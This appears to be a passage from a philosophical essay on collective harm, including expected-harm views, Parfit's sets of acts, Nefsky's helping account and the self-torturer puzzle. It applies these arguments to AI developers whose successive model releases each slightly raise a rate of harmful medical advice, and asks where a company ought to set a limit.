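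The two trips then have the same expected value. If the expected harm does not outweigh the pleasure, Lavish does nothing wrong on any Sunday. If it does, Green does wrong by driving to her hike. Nefsky finds both conclusions hard to believe.

Nefsky takes the first possibility seriously because of another of Budolfson's arguments. He argues that so many people emit greenhouse gas that any threshold Lavish's drive crosses would have been crossed a tiny fraction of a second later without her. Nefsky allows that if global emissions peak just as they reach a threshold, every earlier drive made a difference, but she thinks such a coincidence very unlikely. This exception is Kagan's correction again, with the peak in place of the day's total.

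Broome argues in *Against Denialism* (2019) that every individual's emissions do expected harm. Part of his case is that the atmosphere is chaotic, so a single Sunday drive will completely change the world's weather a few decades later. Nefsky answers that a random disturbance is as likely to prevent a typhoon as to cause one. Bakshi similarly objects in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"* (2023) that breathing out and staying at home also disturb the atmosphere, so Broome's argument seems to condemn people for taking a breath they could have skipped.

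These objections succeed against an appeal to chaos alone, but Broome's case rests mainly on averages. Nobody can trace a particular typhoon to a particular drive, but computer simulations show that more carbon dioxide means a warmer climate. Breathing is different because people breathe out carbon that plants recently took from the air. Bakshi thinks Broome can't use this reply, since only expected harm matters on Broome's view. That seems mistaken, because the expected harm of an act depends on how much carbon it adds to the air overall.

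In *The focus on emissions*, Broome also estimates, very roughly, that emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide shortens people's lives by four hours in total. A typical European emits 560 tonnes in a lifetime, which would shorten other people's lives by about three months. A Sunday drive that emits 25 kilograms would shorten them by about six minutes. This average is a fair guide to a single drive only if harm rises roughly in proportion to emissions. Broome argues that it does, according to the summaries in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*.

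Losing six minutes of life matters, but a consequentialist could reasonably wonder whether it outweighs an afternoon's pleasure. The answer may depend on what else Lavish could do. Broome puts the price of preventing a tonne of emissions at about $10, so Lavish could take the drive and pay 25 cents to prevent as much elsewhere as the drive emits. Taking the drive without paying looks hard to defend by comparison.

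### A frivolous release and a valuable one

Suppose two releases each have a flaw that is expected to cause 100 poisonings a year. One adds a set of celebrity voices. The other explains prescriptions in forty more languages, which prevents 300 poisonings a year. Because the benefits differ, the expected-harm view counts against the celebrity voices and in favour of the translations, unless the developer could offer the translations without the flaw. If another month of safety training would remove the flaw, releasing the model now should be compared with releasing the repaired model a month later. The value of the translations then does very little to justify releasing the flawed model, since people would get nearly all of that value either way.

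Nefsky's problem appears when the benefits match as well. Suppose two companies each release a model with celebrity voices, and the two releases have the same benefit and expected harm. One company has raised its rate of harmful advice nineteen times before. The other has spent three years bringing its rate down, and this is its first lapse. The calculation leads to the same verdict on both releases, despite the companies' different records.

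In this case the verdict seems acceptable. Few people would excuse the careful company for exposing the public to 100 expected poisonings a year for a novelty. Nefsky's objection depends on the harm being very unlikely, and she says that if each drive had a fairly high chance of doing substantial harm, it would not be implausible to forbid Green's hike. Her doubt about whether any one drive matters is also weaker here, because skipping Lavish's drive delays the next threshold by only a fraction of a second, while skipping release 3 delays each later crossing by three months, provided that no rival fills the gap. The dilemma returns for releases with very small effects, such as a slightly worse model with a few hundred users.

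Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, defend the calculation even for Green. They separate how strong a person's reason to refrain is from whether she acts wrongly. Green has as much reason to skip her drive as Lavish has, but on a view they take from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, whether an act is wrong depends partly on whether blame or guilt would be appropriate, and that varies with the context. Nefsky had anticipated a similar argument. She agrees that a patient mother who snaps at her children once has done wrong even if nobody should criticise her, but insists that Green has done nothing wrong at all, which leaves the two sides with only conflicting intuitions.

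Nye and colleagues have a stronger argument that reasons to act depend on expected benefits. They imagine a worker who can help to organise a union on either the day shift or the night shift. The day shift needs three organisers, and three others will come forward if a childcare bill passes, which has a 50% chance. Her help there will be either unnecessary or insufficient. The night shift needs four organisers, and she has a 50% chance of persuading three others to join her. With her help, each shift has a 50% chance of success, but she should choose the night shift because she could make a difference only there. Similarly, a safety team with time to repair only one flaw should choose the repair that prevents the most expected harm.

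Nefsky's own solution drops the verdict on single trips and requires people to keep their total emissions low enough over time, which Green does and Lavish doesn't. Nefsky points out that calculating the expected harm of a whole way of life wouldn't give the same result on the standard version of the theory, because the verdict on a set of acts has to agree with the verdicts on its members. If Lavish's Sundays are wrong as a set, at least some of her drives are wrong, and so is Green's trip, which is no different from those.

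### Weighing many small benefits

The condition that B must exceed g raises a separate problem, which Nefsky illustrated with a variant of the Harmless Torturers that has only one victim. Each torturer adds a fifth of a barely noticeable pain and gets a pleasant back massage for doing so. The massage seems worth more than the extra pain, so the expected-harm view appears to permit every torturer to go ahead.

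Chappell replies that much depends on the details. A slight increase in pain that lasts for decades could easily outweigh a brief massage, and a consequentialist may give extra weight to a victim who is already badly off. If the torturers' total gain from the massages still exceeds the victim's loss, the case raises the old question of whether many small pleasures can justify one person's agony. That question is separate from whether single acts make a difference.

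This is a good diagnosis, but it leaves developers with a convenient defence. If a model saves ten million people a minute a day, its developer could set that very large total benefit against the 100 poisonings. Kagan's formula can be applied only after someone has decided how to compare the two, and it doesn't include a method for doing so.

### When the outcome is already known

The expected-harm view depends on people not knowing whether their own act will trigger harm. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist may have no objection when someone knows that hers won't. He imagines a customer who is given proof that the butcher orders chickens in multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy one today. Hers would be the 67th purchase, so she knows that no extra chicken will suffer because of it. Unless her example encourages other people to eat chicken, a consequentialist has no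 objection to her buying one.

To claim the same excuse for release 3, a developer would have to know both where the next step lies and how far the series will go. If it could show that the first step is at 3.1% and that it will never let the rate pass 3.0%, it would have a good answer to the charge that releases 1 to 5 bring a crossing nearer. But that answer includes a promise about future models, and no test of release 3 can show that the developer will keep it.

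The excuse is more troubling when many parties share it. Suppose twenty companies each release a model on the same day, and each release adds 0.2 points to the rate of harmful advice across the market. They all know that the rate will reach 6.0% and that the last step is at 5.1%. Each company can correctly say that without its own model the rate would have been 5.8% and just as many people would have been poisoned. Together the companies cause 2,000 poisonings a year, and on Kagan's reasoning none of them has done anything a consequentialist should condemn.

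Nye and colleagues answer cases like this with two points from Norcross. The first is that in practice nobody can be certain the outcome is settled, which is a fair reply for most real companies. The second is that people do have much weaker reasons to refrain when the outcome is almost certainly settled. On this view, the reason to refrain shrinks as the companies become surer of the total, even though the number of people poisoned stays the same.

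## The view that a release can be wrong as part of a harmful set

The twenty companies that release on the same day together cause 2,000 poisonings a year, and each can show that its own model made no difference. One way to fault them is to look at what the releases do together. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit suggested that when several acts together harm people, each act may be wrong even if it harms nobody by itself. He also suggested that someone may have a duty to do an act that helps nobody by itself, if it is one of several that together benefit people.

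Parfit's simplest illustration has two gunmen who shoot him at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so each gunman can truthfully say that Parfit would have died anyway. But if neither had fired, he would have lived. On this principle, each shot is wrong because it is one of two that together harm him.

### Who belongs to the set

The principle needs a limit, as Gunnemyr (2021) explains in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*. Suppose Fred Astaire is dancing in the distance, unaware of the shooting. If neither the shots nor the dance had happened, Parfit would have lived, so the three acts also form a set that harms him. To exclude Astaire, Parfit counted only the smallest group of people such that, if they had all acted differently, nobody would have been harmed. The two gunmen form such a group without Astaire.

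This works as long as preventing the harm would have required every member of the group to act differently. Gunnemyr describes three neighbours who each own a boat on the same lake. The lake's ecosystem will collapse if two or more of them use a cheap, toxic paint, and all three do. Any two of them could have saved the lake by choosing a different paint, so there are three equally small groups, and each owner can blame the other two.

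The group of twenty includes even more companies than the harm required, so five of them would have had to hold back to keep the rate below the last step at 5.1%. There are 15,504 ways to choose those five, and any one company can point to 11,628 that leave it out.

Gunnemyr credits the philosopher Bart Gruzalski with the objection that there is no smallest group in an imperceptible-difference case. Suppose a group of Harmless Torturers is large enough that the victims would have felt no pain if the whole group had stayed at home. If one member had gone to work after all, no victim would have noticed, so a group with one member fewer would also have been enough. The same reasoning applies to each smaller group. Nefsky says in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that Parfit later admitted that his limits excluded the acts he was trying to capture.

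A natural repair is to include in the set everyone whose act contributed to the harm, but this changes the view. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is Not About the Worth of Mere Participation*, argues that a gunman belongs to the set because his shot has a tendency to cause the death. If the shot is wrong, it is wrong because of that tendency, and his membership in the set gives no further reason.

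Parfit (1988) came to a similar conclusion in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, where he withdrew his appeal to sets of acts: "I now believe that the mistake was mine." He argued that to say who is in the group, we have to pick out the people whose acts have real but imperceptible effects. Those effects explain why the acts are wrong, so we don't need to appeal to the group.

Parfit supported this with the case of a torturer who invites his visiting nephew to press the button on one of the torture machines. The machines are already half primed, and the uncle says that lightning did it. If that is true, the nephew would be acting alone, but if the uncle is lying and other torturers primed them, the nephew would be joining a group. The victims would feel the same either way, and Parfit thought the objection to pressing the button was the same too.

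Parfit now held that the gunmen act wrongly together, although neither does so individually, if each knows for certain that the other will shoot. (If they had agreed to shoot, each did wrong earlier, by making the other more likely to shoot.) Real companies are seldom so certain about one another. A company that holds back can't add to the poisonings, and if four others do the same, one more region copes. Parfit thought that even a slight chance of this gives a consequentialist reason to hold back, but he assumed that holding back involved no loss. If a company withholds a useful model and too few others join it, the public loses the model's benefits and avoids none of the harm.

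### Helping without making a difference

Parfit's retreat leaves him without an answer to people who deny that a pain can get imperceptibly worse. Nefsky tries to answer them by showing that an act can count towards an outcome without changing it. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, considers a voter who sees her vote for Hillary Clinton as real progress towards a Clinton victory, although she doesn't expect it to decide the election. Nefsky thinks the voter is right about something important, and her 2017 paper *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* develops the idea into a theory.

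Her main example, Drops of Water, is Parfit's desert case with ten thousand thirsty men and ten thousand people with a pint each, so that one pint gives each man a single extra drop. Nefsky argues that pouring in a pint can still help, by which she means that it can be a part of the cause that is not superfluous. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, states two conditions that must both hold when the person acts:

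1. It is possible that the outcome will fail to occur, at least partly because too few people do acts of this type.
2. It is possible that the outcome will occur, at least partly because enough people do.

Both hold in Drops of Water as long as nobody knows how many others will give. If the cart is already full, the men can no longer go thirsty because too few people gave, and another pint would just overflow.

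An act can be part of the cause of an outcome and still be superfluous. Asker imagines passengers bailing water out of a sinking ship with buckets. Unknown to them, the ship has infallible pumps that will start automatically just before it is too late. If the passengers bail fast enough, their work is part of what keeps the ship afloat. But the pumps would have kept it afloat anyway, so no bucketful helps. Without the pumps, every bucketful would help, even if no single one determined whether the ship sank.

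When the outcome is bad, the same two conditions give people a reason not to act. Suppose that patients are slowly losing the habit of checking medical advice with a pharmacist, and that this harm has no steps, so no single release weakens the habit enough to matter to anyone. Release 3 would raise the rate of harmful advice from 2.4% to 2.6%. When the developer is about to ship it, the series might still stop at 3.0% and the habit survive because too few worse models followed, or the series might go on to 6.0% and the habit die out because enough worse models followed. Both conditions hold, so the developer has a reason not to ship release 3, even though it crosses no threshold.

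If every pharmacy in the country has already arranged to close, the habit will die out whatever anyone releases, so the first condition fails. Release 3 may be part of what ends the habit, but it is superfluous, and Nefsky's account gives the developer no reason to hold it back.

Developers shouldn't use this excuse too quickly, because when one harm becomes certain, a worse one often isn't yet. Once the rate has passed 5.1% and the helpline has failed in four regions, another release can't contribute to those failures, but it can contribute to a fifth. Asker makes the same point about climate change, which will continue whatever people do but could still become more or less severe.

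The twenty companies are a harder case. If their total is certain, none of them helps to cause the poisonings, and Nefsky's view gives no more grounds to fault them than Kagan's does. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, accepts results of this kind. She distinguishes the problem of how to prevent a harm that is not yet inevitable from that of why anyone should avoid taking part in a harm that is. She feels that the last Harmless Torturer has some reason not to press the button even when the full harm is inevitable, but she thinks that may need a separate explanation.

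Gunnemyr offers an explanation that could cover some of these cases, based on a theory he developed with Caroline Touborg. On this theory, people have a reason to avoid an act that makes a harm more "secure", that is, further from not happening. If one company had not released its model, four of the other nineteen would have had to hold back to save the last region, and its release raised that number to five. So each company made the last region's failure more secure, provided we treat it as a real possibility that several companies would hold back, which a company that is sure of its rivals' plans will deny.

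### Taking part

Perhaps it is wrong simply to take part, whether or not one's own contribution helps. Nefsky describes the philosopher Christopher Kutz's theory that people take part in a collective act when they intend to do their part in a shared project. Each is then an "inclusive" author of what the group does and can say "we did it". Suppose two friends go on a picnic, and one spreads the blanket over a flower bed while the other fetches drinks from the car. The friend at the car did nothing wrong, but on Kutz's view he too owes the gardener some response, such as an apology or help with the cost.

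This fits the people inside one company quite well. The engineer who trained release 3 and the manager who approved release 14 worked on the same product, and both can say "we" when they talk about the rise to 6.0%. The twenty rivals fit badly because they have no shared project, and Kutz calls harms like theirs "unstructured". The picnic example also shows that a person can be accountable without having acted wrongly, so a company might owe the poisoned patients compensation even if it had no reason to withhold its model.

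Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren proposed a version in 2020 that doesn't depend on intentions. As Nefsky describes it, someone takes part in causing a harm if her act adds to the underlying quantity and that quantity causes the harm because enough others add to it too. This gives her a reason not to perform the act. All twenty companies take part in this sense, whatever they intended.

Nefsky objects that such views either rely on an unstated assumption that the act is useful or give a reason that people could satisfy by doing something else. Suppose a woman is wondering whether to pour in her pint, since it seems useless. Telling her that she would be doing her part doesn't answer her doubt, because pouring is her part only if it is of some use. If doing her part just means showing concern for the thirsty men, she could keep her water and hold up a supportive banner. A developer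 could likewise publish a statement of concern about bad medical advice and release the model anyway.

Wieland and van Oeveren seem to escape this objection, since adding to a quantity doesn't have to be useful. Nefsky replies with cases in which adding is plainly useless. In one, three walkers meet two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. One walker has a five-dollar bill and another has a ten, which together buy three bars. The third has only a quarter. If he adds it, the machine will hold $15.25 instead of $15 but still give out three bars. The participation view implies that he has a moral reason to add the quarter, which is hard to believe.

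In her example of harm, a villain is flooding a canal to drown a man. A passer-by who gets into the water to rescue him raises it very slightly, but it would be absurd to say that she is taking part in the drowning. An equivalent AI model might be one that a charity releases only to poisons specialists, who check every answer. Its mistakes add to the number of harmful answers without putting anyone at risk.

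Even if taking part did matter, it would be a poor guide to action. Wieland and van Oeveren say that participation has no degrees, so someone who adds a single drop to the cart takes part as fully as someone who adds a pint. If everyone gave only a drop, the men would stay thirsty. In the same way, a developer that cut the rise from 0.2 points to 0.02 would be taking part as much as before, so avoiding participation would give it no reason to make the cut.

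The reason is also the same when the outcome is inevitable. Nefsky imagines that Bill Gates has set up a machine that will fill the cart however many people give, and points out that each person would still have the same participation-based reason to pour. In a later version of Wieland's view, the reason is strongest when the outcome is certain, which is when holding back achieves least. That makes little sense for someone trying to prevent harm, but more for a company that wants to avoid taking part in a harm it can't prevent. A company may be unable to prevent a harm because someone else would do the same thing in its place, as in the cases Venkatesh (2023) discusses in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*.

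### Machines and slippery floors

Nefsky's conditions refer to other "acts of this type", and Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, asks why the other contributions have to be acts. In his first case there are no other altruists, only a machine that will pour either 9,999 pints into the cart or none. The chance of success is the same as in Drops of Water. Fanciullo suspects most people will think it pointless to add a pint, because the machine determines the outcome. But the men might still go thirsty for lack of water, so Nefsky seems committed to saying there is a reason to add it.

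She could reply that machines don't act, so the men's thirst would not be due to too few acts. Fanciullo then changes the case to 9,999 machines, each of which may or may not pour in one pint. If what machines do doesn't count as acting, nobody has a reason to add a pint here either, even if everyone else on earth is in the desert and will die without enough water.

Fanciullo next replaces the machines with selfish people on a slippery floor, who don't intend to give but may fall and fling their water into the cart. Because flinging it would still be an act of adding water, Nefsky has to say there is a reason to contribute here, although the case seems much like the one with 9,999 machines. Fanciullo concludes that if it matters who the other contributors are, that is because of what they intend, and that Nefsky's account doesn't explain why their intentions should matter.

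The case of the many machines is a weaker objection if Nefsky stops requiring the other contributions to be acts. Suppose that half the rise in harmful advice comes from errors that spread through an online drug database without anyone deciding to spread them. A developer would have hardly less reason to stop adding to the rise than if the other half came from rivals. Parfit's case of the nephew and the lightning supports the same conclusion. The case of the single machine remains a difficulty, and something like it could happen in a market that one company dominates. If that company's next model will determine whether the helpline copes, a start-up with a few hundred users may reasonably doubt that its own release matters, yet Nefsky's conditions still appear to hold.

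### Asker's three conditions

Asker judges the helping account by Nefsky's own standards. From Nefsky's objections to other theories, including the objection that the expected harm of a single act may be too small to count for much, she draws three conditions for success:

- **Weightiness:** the reason must be strong enough that a minor pleasure or convenience doesn't easily outweigh it.
- **Generalizability:** the account must find a reason of that strength in all the cases of concern.
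- **Connectedness:** it must be a reason specifically to do acts of the type that could together bring about, or prevent, the outcome.

Nefsky holds that the strength of a helping reason depends on how serious the outcome is, how much the act could contribute, and how open the outcome is, with an even chance counting as most open. Asker applies this to someone deciding whether to forgo a single purchase of chicken. The purchase is a small part of the market, new laws or new ways of farming may matter far more, and too few people may join in time. The person therefore has only a small chance of making a small contribution, and their enjoyment of chicken could easily outweigh that reason. So on Nefsky's account, helping reasons are not always weighty.

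Asker argues against the claim that any chance of helping, however slim, gives a strong reason to act. She says a defender of expected harm could claim the same about any chance of making a difference. She adds that people need some evidence that their act could help, so they can't gain a strong reason just by not knowing how slim the chance is.

This is convincing for someone buying chicken, but less so for a developer that makes all twenty releases. That developer's models are the main cause of the rise, much as the pints are the main cause of relief in Drops of Water. Asker allows that the account may succeed in simpler cases like Drops of Water. A small company in a crowded market is more like the person buying chicken.

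Asker thinks connectedness fails because there is no principled way to say which acts are of the same type. If the type is "pouring in a pint", someone who pours in nine-tenths of a pint is doing something else. If it is "adding water", a single drop qualifies, though one drop from each person would relieve nobody. Gunnemyr has a similar worry about a car with a steam engine that runs on fossil fuel. There will never be enough steam cars to change the climate, so its driver has a climate-related reason to leave it at home only if we describe it as a fossil-fuel car. A developer could exploit the same ambiguity by describing its release as "a model with celebrity voices", since there will never be enough of those to overwhelm a helpline.

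A sensible reply is to count every release that raises the rate of harmful advice, with a stronger reason against releases that raise it more. Asker agrees that this goes "a long way", although it still doesn't identify the acts that could together do the harm. That gap seems unimportant for releases, because a developer that splits a rise of 0.2 points into ten rises of 0.02 would have ten weaker reasons, one against each release.

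### The missing weight

On Nefsky's account, a critic can object to release 3 even if its developer proves that no patient is worse off because of it. The critic has to show that the release adds to something that could do harm, that it is not yet settled whether the harm will happen, and that enough similar releases may follow. This is easier than finding a threshold. But it establishes only a reason against the release, and the developer may have good reasons for it.

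The model described earlier prevents 300 poisonings a year by explaining prescriptions in forty more languages. If its flaw is expected to cause 100, the expected-harm view can weigh those against the 300 prevented. If the flaw makes no difference by itself, there is no number of expected poisonings to weigh against the 300. Nefsky's three factors can show that the reason against one release is stronger than the reason against another, but not whether either is strong enough to outweigh preventing 300 poisonings.

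Parfit rejected giving each act an equal share of the total harm unless the average effect of an act is the same as its marginal effect, the difference made by one more. For the twenty companies, an equal share is 2,000 ÷ 20, or 100 poisonings a year per release. But if the companies know the total in advance, the marginal effect of each release is zero. Releasing a model that also prevents ten poisonings a year would then be well worth it by the marginal measure and clearly not by the average.

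Under Parfit's original principle, the developer could also appeal to a beneficial set. The translations may be one of many releases that together make medicines much safer for people who can't read the label. That would count in favour of releasing them even if they benefited nobody on their own, and the principle doesn't settle which of the two sets should determine whether the release is wrong.

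## The view that the fault lies in the series, not in any one release

When one company makes all twenty releases, it is like Parfit's torturer in the Bad Old Days, who makes every turn of the dial himself. A critic therefore doesn't need a theory about sets of acts to work out who else is responsible. The critic can accept nearly everything the developer says about any one release and still object that it kept releasing models with no idea of where to stop.

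Philosophers have worked out this objection mainly for a stranger case, in which the person at the dial is also the victim.

### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may try out all the settings, but then he must return to the one he was on and either stay there or move up by one. Each move up earns him $10,000, and he can never move down again. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, but at the top he would be in excruciating pain.

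Every week the offer looks excellent. If he always accepts, then after about nineteen years he has $10 million and would gladly return all of it to go back to 0. His preferences run in a circle, where "<" means that he would rather stop at the setting on the right:

setting 0 < setting 1 < setting 2 < … < setting 1,000 < setting 0

The usual theory of rational choice is little help to the self-torturer, because under it people act irrationally if they pass up an available option that they prefer, all things considered. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou points out in *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that this rules out stopping at any setting below 1,000, since he would always prefer to stop one setting higher. Quinn thought that most people face milder versions of the problem. In an example quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), one more bite of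 food gives pleasure and makes nobody look fatter, but a great many bites do make a person look fatter.

A developer may likewise prefer release 6 to release 5 and release 7 to release 6, and still think the starting model was better overall than release 20.

But the self-torturer feels the current himself, so his mistake is one of prudence. A developer collects the revenue while its users get the bad advice, and if it cares only about revenue, it may never regret anything. To apply the puzzle to developers, a critic has to add that a developer ought to care about limiting harm to its users, whether or not it does. That is a modest moral claim, and few companies would deny it in public. A developer that runs its models on its own computers can also return to an earlier version, which makes it harder to excuse for keeping a more harmful one in use.

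### A stopping point chosen in advance

Quinn advised the self-torturer to look at the whole series before he starts, choose a reasonable place to stop, and keep to it. Neighbouring settings are too close to compare, so he should compare settings further apart. In an example from White's *The Problem of Self-Torture* (2015), the man considers only every fiftieth setting. He finds 300 better than every lower setting on the list and 350 definitely worse than one of them, so he plans to stop at 300.

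A developer could do the same with every fifth release. With ten million sensitive conversations a month, release 5 gives 100,000 more harmful answers a month than the starting model, and release 10 gives 200,000 more. Suppose the developer judges that the improvements up to release 5 justify the extra 100,000, but that the improvements up to release 10 don't justify the extra 200,000. It should then plan to keep the rate of harmful advice at or below 3.0%, the level at release 5. It can still release new models that stay within that limit.

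On this account, releases 1 to 5 are permissible but release 6 is not, because it breaks a reasonable plan, even though it adds the same 0.2 points as each earlier release. White quotes Quinn's rule that a reasonable strategy "still binds" if it correctly anticipated all the facts, including facts about the agent's preferences. The company knew from the start that customers would like release 6 better than release 5, so that preference is no reason to change the plan. Evidence that the bad answers do much less damage than expected would be a reason to change it.

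White objects that this explains the mistake only when there is a plan to break. Suppose the self-torturer makes no plan, assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad, never does, and ends up at 1,000. He has broken no resolution, yet he has clearly gone wrong. Replying that he should have made a plan doesn't help much, because another man with no plan might stop in time and avoid the main error.

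White proposes judging each step by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt at the outset, whether or not anyone adopted them. When the man moves from 399 to 400, he also completes a move from 0 to 400, and he must be able to defend the whole move. White thinks it is a mistake to compare each setting only with "the shifting baseline of its immediate predecessor". Without a rule like this, a company could escape criticism by never setting itself a limit.

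White uses a promise to bring home some milk to explain why earlier steps matter, even though people are usually told to ignore what they can no longer change. If the shop on your way home unexpectedly closes early, you have an excuse for arriving without any, but if it closes while you are at the pub, you ought to walk to the late-night market. Going to the pub wasn't wrong, but you are responsible for the evening as a whole. Similarly, a developer at release 12 may say that returning to a lower rate would now mean rebuilding features that millions of customers rely on. This is a poor excuse, because the developer's own releases created the difficulty.

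White's rule applies only to someone who was able to plan for the series and knew, or should have known, that some ways of continuing would be unreasonable. A company whose business is to release a new model every few months easily meets that condition, but one that expected to make only one release does not.

### When no single step is the mistake

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), think the man doesn't need a plan. They compare him to someone writing a book. The book needs many hours of work but no particular hour, so on any Sunday the author could read one more newspaper article and still finish. An author who reads one more article every time never finishes, though no single article is to blame.

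They call such an undertaking a vague project, and they think its failure can be "top-down", meaning that a pattern of action can be irrational even though no action in it is. The self-torturer has two vague projects, making enough money and living relatively free of pain. Together these require him to stop somewhere acceptable and permit him to refuse the money on many different occasions, but they don't settle which one. If he never refuses, he has failed, even though there is no particular turn of the dial that he should have refused.

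This is the purest version of the view. It can explain why the same release might be acceptable as a one-off and still belong to an unacceptable series. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine an amnesiac self-torturer who each week has forgotten the earlier turns and has no reason to expect more. Each choice seems reasonable, even though he ends in agony. A developer that compares each model only with the one before it reasons like the amnesiac, even though it has records of every earlier release.

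The account also covers risks that don't build up physically. Tenenbaum and Raffman consider the possibility that each cigarette carries its own small, independent chance of causing cancer. Suppose that each of twenty releases has an independent 0.5% chance of leading to some disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then:

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

A company might reasonably accept a 0.5% risk for one very useful model and refuse a 9.5% risk for the whole line of models. Tenenbaum and Raffman similarly think a smoker can rationally have a few cigarettes and then quit, even though the last cigarette refused was no more dangerous than the first one smoked.

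White complains that they say too little about when a vague project justifies giving something up. If a nearby nuclear plant leaks radiation, you shouldn't stay in your office to work on an article that you could just as well write at home, even though writing is part of a worthwhile project. A developer faces the reverse difficulty. Its general aim of keeping harm low permits it to hold back some releases, but if release 6 would save many lives, surely the developer may not hold that one back.

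This account is also less useful for preventing harm than for explaining it afterward. A board that meets before each release wants to know whether to approve this model, but from the account it can conclude only that it must refuse some model before the accumulated harm gets too bad.

### The search for the bad step

Defenders of the usual theory reply that there must be a bad step, an argument Budolfson (2024) sets out in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*. Another $10,000 is worth less to a man who already has millions than to a man who has nothing, while another unit of pain is as bad as before. So at some setting the next step harms him more than it benefits him, and he should stop there. Economists use the same reasoning to find the best level of pollution.

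Applied to releases, with b for the benefit of each one and h for its harm, the argument is a short sum:

(b₁ − h₁) + (b₂ − h₂) + … + (b₂₀ − h₂₀) = total benefit − total harm

If the releases' total harm is greater than their total benefit, at least one release must have done more harm than good. The fault therefore doesn't lie only in the series.

The sum is correct if the benefits and harms of each release have definite sizes on a single scale. Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that vague projects can be measured in this way. The philosopher Luke Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016), objects that their argument against the usual theory fails if such projects are merely examples of the puzzle about heaps. Budolfson also raises a problem for the defenders with the case of a man who starts at the best setting and may move up only once. The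 extra pain seems insignificant and the extra $10,000 does not, so it may seem rational for him to move up even though he knows he will be slightly worse off.

Even if there is a best setting, the self-torturer can't know at the start where it is. Budolfson points out that the man has never lived with that much pain or that much money, so he seemingly can't plan wisely to stop at a particular number. Budolfson suggests that he go on until he can tell that he has passed the best setting, and then stop. That is sensible advice for someone who risks only his own comfort. But a developer that followed it would learn from the harm to its users that it had gone too far, so it has good reason to set a limit below the level it guesses to be best and to raise the limit only on evidence.

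### Why not one more?

Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine a self-torturer who plans to stop at 25, changes her mind when she gets there, and stops at 26. She has more money, she can't feel the difference, and 26 is still an acceptable place to stop. It is hard to see what she did wrong, or what a developer does wrong if it planned to stop at 3.0% and releases one more model at 3.2%.

The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks she should expect to regret abandoning her plan. If she abandons it because the next step looks attractive, she has little reason to think she will keep to a later plan, and she may go all the way to 1,000. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that a rational person has good reason to expect to stop before an outcome she finds plainly unacceptable. For example, people who take a break from an important memo to browse the web usually get back to work in time, without having decided on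 the exact second.

They are right about people who reliably stop in time, but a company has less reason to trust itself to do so. The managers who approve release 6 may have left by release 15, and the argument for each new model will be as good as the argument for the last. It helps to have what Scott Alexander, in a LessWrong post about slippery slopes, calls a "Schelling fence", a line that people hold because it is easy to recognise. The name refers to the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on the same option because it stands out.

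Elson makes a similar case for targets in the University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026). He would accept £50,000 for an occasional ache in his arm, but admits that £40,000 or £60,000 would be just as reasonable. People aim for eight hours of sleep rather than seven hours and fifty-five minutes, and governments aim to limit global warming to 2°C, but the reasons for these targets are too vague to rule out slightly different ones. Elson still thinks we should keep to the climate target.

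The position of the fence is therefore arbitrary, but only within a range. In a 2023 book that Budolfson discusses, Andreou argues that people can rank broad categories of outcome, such as terrible and fantastic, even when their preferences between neighbouring settings form a cycle. It is irrational for them to end up in a worse category when a better one is available, but they may rationally stop anywhere within the best one. A fence marks one point in that range. A developer that moves its fence from 3.0% to 3.2% may still be within the range, but it has accepted an argument that works equally well for 3.4%.

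A fence at "no worse than the starting model" is easier to recognise than one at 3.0%, and easier to defend because the company doesn't have to explain why it chose a particular number. But it would also forbid the first five releases, which the company judged to be worth their harm. A fence at 6.0% would be as easy to recognise as one at 3.0% but would protect hardly anyone, so a company still needs the comparison with the starting model to decide roughly where to put its fence.

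### Several hands on the dial

A fixed stopping point is useful when one person controls the dial. When twenty companies each turn it once, a company that stops can't prevent the others from continuing. The one-person and many-person puzzles are similar enough that Arntzenius and McCarthy treated them together in *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), but a remedy for one may do little for the other.

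Take the twenty companies that release on the same day, with the helpline's breaking points at 2.1%, 3.1%, 4.1% and 5.1%.

| What the companies do | Rate of harmful advice | Poisonings a year |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty add 0.2 points | 6.0% | 2,000 |
| One company adds nothing, the rest add 0.2 | 5.8% | 2,000 |
| Five companies add nothing, the rest add 0.2 | 5.0% | 1,500 |
| All twenty add 0.05 points | 3.0% | 500 |

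One company holding back protects nobody, but if all twenty limit themselves to a quarter of the planned rise, each can still release a model, and 1,500 fewer people are poisoned each year.

Kahn concludes that in cases like this a person's main duty is to help set up and maintain an institution that prevents the harm reliably and fairly. She prefers this to separate acts of restraint for several reasons. A government can divide the burden in more complicated ways than an informal rule can. More people will comply with a law, partly because they respect or fear it and partly because they expect others to comply too. A government can also choose one rule where several would work. Left to themselves, some of the twenty companies might cap their rates, others might delay their releases, and others might do nothing because they doubted that anyone else would act.

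Kahn writes about individual people, but her reasons also apply to companies. She describes a duty to take steps towards a joint solution and adjust them to what others do. This might mean supporting an existing regulator, pressing for its reform or founding something new. On this account, a company has failed in its duty if it ignored the talks or worked to defeat them, but not merely because they collapsed.

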